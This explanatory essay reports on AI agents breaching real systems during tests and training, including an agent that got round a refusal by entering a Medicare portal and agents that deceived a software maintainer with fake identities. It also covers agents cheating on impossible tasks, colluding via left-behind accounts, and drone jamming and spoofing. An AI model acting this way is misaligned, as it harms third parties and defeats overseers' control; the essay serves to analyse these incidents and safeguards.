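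OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In the statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests.

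While looking for the hidden information it needed in a cybersecurity exercise, Claude came across real systems and mistook them for part of the exercise, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It broke in using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to PBS. In one case it reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines, according to maxrave.dev's *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents*. The earliest incident happened in April, three months before the review. Anthropic could reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports.

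In this case, the operator unintentionally misled the agent. A human security tester given the same false briefing might have attacked the same systems, although a careful one might have wondered why a sealed simulation contained a public software registry. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

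### The Australian Medicare portal

In mid-June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in Australia asked for data and was refused. Although nobody had asked it to hack anything, it then entered an old portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health system. It copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The data were aggregated, and the government does not believe the agent reached anyone's personal information.

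OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a general address for reporting security flaws. Emails and texts covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays on the government's side as well. Medicare was one of at least four Australian government sites that agents had entered.

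In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the intrusion should not have happened. He said the company now watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae reports that, with this system, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours.

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the case. The recommendations include mandatory reporting of such incidents and work on a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent them. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police had opened no criminal investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

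### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it compared seven models on two simulated networks, giving each agent a security challenge to solve. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

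In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems. One agent left notes offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind.

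AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. It found no evidence of real-world harm. It cautions that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and that it can't be certain when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. Still, AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

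### Configuration, monitoring and conduct

Each incident had three kinds of cause.

| Incident | What people had set up | Time before the operator noticed | What the agents did themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, and training that had rewarded cheating | Nine days after the attack began, eight weeks after staff first saw warning signs | Joined an attack they recognised as out of bounds |
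| Anthropic's tests | Open internet access, and instructions saying there was none | About three months in the earliest case | Attacked real systems, apparently taking them for the exercise |
| Medicare | Training with no alarm for unexpected internet use | About eight weeks | Went around a refusal |
| AISI's tests | Open internet access, and some misleading task instructions | Three days | Deceived and pressed real people |

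Human error explains most of what happened at Anthropic. If internet access had been blocked, as Claude's instructions said it was, the same attacks would have stayed inside the exercise. Human error explains less of the Hugging Face breach, because those agents had instructions to use only one specified flaw in the practice target. Redwood Research and METR found that the agents discussed this restriction at length and worked hard to get around it.

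Late monitoring worsened the harm but did not cause it. The agents had been active for three days when general security software detected unusual data leaving the building's systems and raised the alarm. AISI then ended every run within an hour, so people could stop the agents once they knew about the activity. Operators therefore need timely notice as much as they need an off switch.

### Whether the human weakness only moves to an earlier stage

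All four incidents give some support to the view that an autonomous system fails because of the people who chose its task, permissions and training. The human mistakes were ordinary, such as a misunderstanding between two companies and a decision that an alarm could wait. Australia's proposed offence would similarly hold a company responsible for failing to prevent what its agent did.

Preparation does not seem to be the whole explanation, because different models behaved differently in the same tests. AISI reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The comparison is rough, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left and the misleading instructions affected only some runs. But AISI also reports that in some runs an agent took unsanctioned action even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge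 as intended, so correcting the instructions would not have prevented those cases.

OpenAI made the opposite comparison, changing the setup. After the breach, it built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. The figure is preliminary and comes from the company itself. Together with AISI's results, it suggests that the model and the setup each have a large effect, and that changing either might have prevented much of the harm. Assigning each a percentage of the blame therefore makes little sense.

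A setup can also become unsafe when a more capable model is put into it, even if nothing else changes. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A firm that upgrades the model in its assistant may have to review the assistant's existing permissions, even if they caused no trouble for years.

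### Whether these failures have a human counterpart

Redwood Research and METR read the reasoning that agents in the Hugging Face breach wrote down before acting. They found that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. These findings contradict an early account by Fortune (2026), which said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". That account would support the rival view that these incidents were failures of a kind people do not have.

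More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack's main period took part in it. One agent refused after recognising the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, because that would be social engineering. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One noticed exposed credentials but reasoned that reporting them was not its task.

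People also cheat when they have impossible targets and their colleagues are cheating. The agents pressured one another as people do, too. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own test, and then tried to delay. Another urged it to keep the promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent gave in. Cialdini lists both commitment and the example of others among the reasons people comply.

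The agents also had trouble with identity and approval, though no person took part. Any agent could post under another's name, and after one did so by accident, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least one then acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Another agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. A firm that replaces its bookkeeper with agents that instruct and approve one another may therefore still be exposed to impersonation and careless approval.

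These similarities do not show that the agents learned the behaviour from people. OpenAI instead attributes the cooperation to having trained models to work together through an official tool, a habit that carried over to an unofficial channel.

The agents' speed and uniformity are harder to find in human behaviour. Participation rose from about 20% of the active agents to over 90% within hours of one agent finding a way to read Hugging Face's files. In a group of 500 employees, someone would probably have told a manager. Most of the agents were copies of one model and likely to make the same mistake, so having hundreds of them gave little protection against it.

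This evidence also has weaknesses. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and caught them making errors. The investigators checked whether the agents under investigation understood that they were out of bounds in only 10 to 30 transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted.

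### What tests can say about ordinary use

The agents in these incidents worked under very different conditions from a bookkeeper's assistant. Except in the Medicare case, the operators had told the agents to break into something and had switched off filters that customers' versions have. Some of OpenAI's agents could also work for far longer than its products allow. Longer runs and harder tasks both made misbehaviour more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

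The published figures also don't give a rate that a firm could use. Anthropic found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12. Anthropic counted runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, while every agent in AISI's tests had access from the start. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic "do not establish an industry pattern". METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but a list of incidents doesn't show how often agents behaved properly.

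There is a little evidence from ordinary use. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is one company's search of its own records for one kind of incident. Anthropic may also have failed to recognise some incidents in the records, since both it and OpenAI took a long time to notice break-ins by their own agents.

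The Medicare case is the closest to a bookkeeper's situation, even though the agent was still in training. If she asks her assistant to compare timber prices and a wholesaler's website blocks access to its trade rates, the assistant might look for a way around the block. If she asks it to balance accounts that cannot balance because an invoice is missing, it might invent one. Either could happen without anyone deceiving her. Her firm could reduce the risk by letting the assistant report that it cannot finish a job, and by not treating every such report as a failure. The firm would still need to limit which sites and records the assistant can reach, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents ignored clear instructions about what was allowed.

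## Remotely piloted and self-directed machines

Armed forces were reducing people's control over machines before firms had AI agents to supervise. In Ukraine, pilots steer some small attack drones by radio until they hit their targets. With other, similar drones, the pilot chooses the target and onboard software steers the last part of the flight. Comparing the two methods helps show which weaknesses go away when a machine depends less on a distant person.

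### What a remote pilot exposes

The radio link is the easiest part of a remotely piloted drone to attack, because anyone close enough can transmit on the same frequencies. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with a stronger signal. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A drone that enters this area can lose contact with its pilot just before reaching its target. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones too.

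Jamming can make a drone miss its target, but it doesn't let the enemy fly the drone. An enemy can also watch a drone's video feed. HotHardware's *Malware Infects U.S. Drone Computer Systems* notes that many American drones sent unencrypted video to troops on the ground. In 2009, US forces discovered that a $26 program called SkyGrabber could intercept this video.

The computers that crews use to fly drones are harder to reach. In September 2011, the US Air Force found malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, which handled most American drone flights. Shachtman's *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet* reported that it had infected the drones' cockpits, was recording pilots' keystrokes and had survived several attempts to remove it. Air Force Space Command disputed this in *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), which said that the program stole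 login details and did not record keystrokes. The statement also said that the malware was on portable hard drives and a support network separate from the flight controls, and that pilots had never lost control of an aircraft. Two weeks later, another Air Force base was still repeating the keystroke claim on its website.

Neither account describes an attacker steering a drone. Staff used the portable drives to carry files between systems, which suggests how they could have spread the malware. Brookings' *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* also quotes insiders who said the base's administrators tried to fix the problem for weeks without alerting the Air Force's network specialists. The Air Force said those specialists found the malware first and told the base.

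An enemy can also target the crew. In CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, a pilot explains that crews walk the last 5 to 7 kilometres to their positions because Russian drones destroy vehicles on the way. A crew may also receive false information about a target, even without any apparent enemy deception. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) recounts a case from the 1999 Kosovo war in which an American crew launched a camera-guided weapon at the supposed coordinates of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. He could correct the bad instruction because the camera gave him evidence independent of whoever had supplied the coordinates.

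### What onboard guidance changes

With *autonomous final guidance*, the pilot flies the drone towards the target area, finds a target on the video and flips a switch to lock on. One algorithm then follows the target in the picture while another flies the drone. The pilot can lock on from outside a jammer's range, so losing the link no longer ends the attack. One Ukrainian company sells the camera and computer for this for $50 to $100.

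CSIS puts the success rate of strikes at about 10% to 20% under manual control and 70% to 80% with autonomous guidance. It bases these figures on interviews rather than a trial. CSIS says that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, and some of those companies may sell guidance systems. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30% to 50% of the time without the software, so it would raise their success rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, compared with the factor of three to four that CSIS reports overall. A strike counts as a success if it hits within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

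The figures also don't show how much of the gain comes from defeating jammers. Even without jamming, manual attacks sometimes fail because pilots make mistakes, hills block the signal, or commands arrive two or three seconds late. Onboard guidance helps with all of these problems.

More recent reports show how quickly the method has spread but do not repeat the comparison. AI-guided drones made up about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases in 2024, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half in 2025. According to the newsletter Trench Art, short-range drones were the first to get AI targeting on a large scale, in 2025, and longer-range drones followed in 2026. RSIS (2026) describes some of these longer-range drones as much harder to jam, with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres.

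Another solution is to keep the pilot and replace the radio. Some drones unwind an optical fibre as they fly, which carries the video and commands. A jammer cannot interfere with the fibre, but the pilot can still make mistakes, get tired or believe a false report. The weight of the cable also reduces how much explosive the drone can carry and how long it can fly. CEPA nevertheless describes fibre-optic drones as dominating the battlefield while crews wait for AI targeting to improve. This suggests the radio link was a bigger problem than the pilot, although crews may also prefer fibre because it is simple.

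| Type of drone | Can jamming the pilot's link stop the final approach? | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Radio control | Yes | The target and the steering |
| Optical fibre | No | The target and the steering |
| Autonomous final guidance | Not after lock-on | The target |
| No link during flight | No | The mission, before launch |

In the first three rows, someone who deceives the pilot about the target can still cause a strike on the wrong vehicle. Onboard guidance may make this worse, because it makes the drone more likely to hit whatever the pilot has chosen.

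### Drones that nobody can contact

CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons in the war in Ukraine in early 2025. A year later, Bondar (2026) judged in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had probably used one. Her evidence is the V2U, a drone that searches for targets using a camera and a small onboard computer. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network. Those intercepted in October and November had no communication equipment, so there was no control signal to jam and a pilot could not intervene.

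Bondar also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked. She interprets this as the drones choosing targets for themselves, but the incident happened before the versions without modems appeared, so an operator could have been involved.

If the drones did choose the target, nobody had to deceive a pilot into attacking civilians. The Russian developers who trained the software and the staff who planned the mission had already made the decisions that mattered. Removing the modem also made it impossible to call the drones back.

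### Misleading a machine that steers itself

A drone without a pilot still has to determine its position. Many drones use satellite signals for this, which an enemy can imitate, a technique called *spoofing*. Unlike jamming, spoofing can send a drone to the wrong place while its instruments appear to work normally. CSIS reports that both sides in Ukraine use it. Removing the pilot doesn't prevent spoofing, and may remove the one person who would notice that the camera view doesn't match the map.

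Drones can navigate without satellite signals by recognising the ground. Some Ukrainian long-range drones compare what their sensors detect with stored satellite and terrain data, along routes of more than 1,000 points. These drones depend on their software to correctly interpret a scene that an enemy can change.

Software makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. Heorhii Volkov, a Ukrainian drone commander, told CEPA that trees confuse AI targeting and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so his operators check each target lock. Russia's cheap Molniya drones use simpler software which, according to Bondar, follows a moving object that stands out from its background once the operator has locked on to a target, without identifying what the object is. A decoy with strong contrast might therefore draw the drone away from a real vehicle. CSIS says that some more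 advanced systems recognise decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. These systems need constant retraining as the enemy changes its methods.

An attacker can also use adversarial images. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warned that neural networks can misidentify such images with high confidence, and that nobody knew how to eliminate the problem. For a driverless car, the image could be a road sign with a few added marks that a human driver would ignore. If the car used a model that can read, an attacker might also try writing an instruction on the sign, much like the hidden text in an invoice. Neither attack depends on a mistake by the car's operator.

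A pattern that fools one drone is likely to fool others running the same software, just as one forged invoice can fool many copies of an AI assistant. Scharre's worst case is a fleet of weapons that all fail in the same way at the same time.

### The human as a circuit breaker

Scharre accepts that people make mistakes but argues that they are still valuable because they can stop a failure from continuing. In his account, the damage a system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before somebody corrects it. A weapon that needs approval for each shot stops after each one, while one that nobody can supervise may keep firing at the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

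Human approval did not prevent the accidents in Scharre's main example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, even though people were in the loop both times. Scharre argues that the operators then regained control, whereas an autonomous Patriot could have repeated the error. He also cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a computer warning of five American missiles in 1983. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

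The same reasoning changes the invented risk calculation for the bookkeeper's firm, which covered only one attack at a time. Suppose her assistant develops a fault and starts making a false payment of £500 every minute. If nobody checks for two hours, the firm loses £60,000. If she has to approve each payment and stops the assistant when she catches a false one, the expected number of false payments that she approves is *r* / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance that she misses any one of them.

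| Arrangement | Expected false payments | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks for two hours | 120 | £60,000 |
| Approver misses 95% | 19 | £9,500 |
| Approver misses half | 1 | £500 |

An approver who is unlikely to stop a one-off theft can therefore still greatly reduce the losses from a repeated one, provided each payment gives her a new chance to notice. If the payments all look alike and she has misunderstood the first, she may approve the rest for the same reason.

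Defense One (2015) proposes "human circuit breakers" for weapons, a term borrowed from the stock market. US regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, after automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in 2010. The article also proposes "human firewalls" against hacking and spoofing. Scharre similarly says that a soldier who hears an order to attack friendly forces can dismiss it as a trick. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) also supports human involvement as a way of managing risk, and asks the US Congress to set a legal minimum for it in lethal force.

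Some opponents of this approach do not want less human control. CNA (2018) argues that people control autonomous weapons most effectively across the whole targeting process, including choosing where and how to use them. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* relies on sound engineering and formal weapons reviews, which apply whether or not a weapon has a human operator. If these earlier controls work, a person who approves the final shot may add little. Horowitz and colleagues also note that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer and could give leaders more time to decide in a crisis.

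Speed is a further objection. Scharre himself observes that a person paired with a chess computer adds nothing in very fast games and may introduce errors, and he sees the same problem in defending against a large missile attack. In Ukraine, jamming is another problem, because a circuit breaker that works by radio fails when the enemy cuts the link. If a drone must wait for approval, the jamming that would have defeated an ordinary pilot can stop it too, and if it continues without approval, it no longer has a circuit breaker.

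The case for human control is therefore strongest where a failure would repeat or spread, and where the person has time, a working connection and some independent evidence. Petrov had little time, but he had a reason, independent of the computer, to doubt its warning. A pilot who watches a blurred picture for two seconds has much less evidence.

### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis can use *remote assistance*, an arrangement between remote control and full autonomy. The car steers and brakes by itself but requests help from a distant worker when its software cannot confidently choose an action. For example, it might stop behind a parked lorry and request permission to cross the centre line. The worker answers or suggests a route, and the car carries out the manoeuvre using its own sensors.

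An attacker who takes over the connection gains less when the remote worker only advises the car instead of driving it. A false answer could send the car the wrong way, but the car can still brake for a pedestrian it detects, unless its designers let the worker override that check. If the attacker jams the connection, the car gets no advice and may block the road, which is usually less dangerous than losing a remote driver at speed.

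Remote assistance for self-driving cars also creates a new dependency. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) warns that coordination between an autonomous system and its operator can itself cause failures. A remote worker sees only what the car sends, and may approve a manoeuvre based on the same mistaken view. If an event confuses hundreds of cars at once, a small team may be unable to answer them all, or may start approving requests without much thought. An attacker could try to cause such a rush by altering a scene that many cars will pass.

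A firm could divide the work in a similar way, letting the bookkeeper answer her assistant's questions but not override the payment system's limits.

### How far the comparison carries over

Onboard guidance helps drones mainly because a pilot otherwise has to supply a continuous control signal. A software agent's operator mostly supplies authority and instructions. If the bookkeeper loses her internet connection for an hour, her assistant may have to wait for an approval, but it doesn't crash as a drone might. The large improvement in drone hit rates therefore gives her firm little reason to expect fewer thefts if it lets the assistant work without her.

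A person instructing an AI assistant is like a drone pilot choosing a target. If the pilot chooses the wrong vehicle, or the person tells the assistant to pay a fake supplier, the software carries out the mistake, and carrying it out more effectively can make the result worse. Software agents can also be fooled by hidden text and persuasive emails, much as a drone's perception can be tricked.

The Creech case suggests keeping critical controls on a separate system. By the Air Force's account, malware on a support network could not reach the flight controls because they were separate. Similarly, if a bookkeeper opens attachments on one computer and approves payments on another device, malware on the first cannot simply approve a payment.

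Some agents in *Agents of Chaos* recognised an impostor and refused to obey, so Scharre's assumption that autonomous systems cannot ignore an order or consider its wider context is less secure for language models. Such refusals are unreliable, but an agent may catch some bad orders that a simple guidance system would follow.

An agent can also do harm for much longer than an attack drone, which usually destroys itself on its first strike. A bookkeeper's AI assistant, for example, still has its login after making a false payment and can make another. The bookkeeper's firm can interrupt the assistant more easily than an army can interrupt a drone, because criminals do not normally jam an office's communications. The firm can keep a way to suspend the assistant's account without going through the assistant or using the bookkeeper's login.
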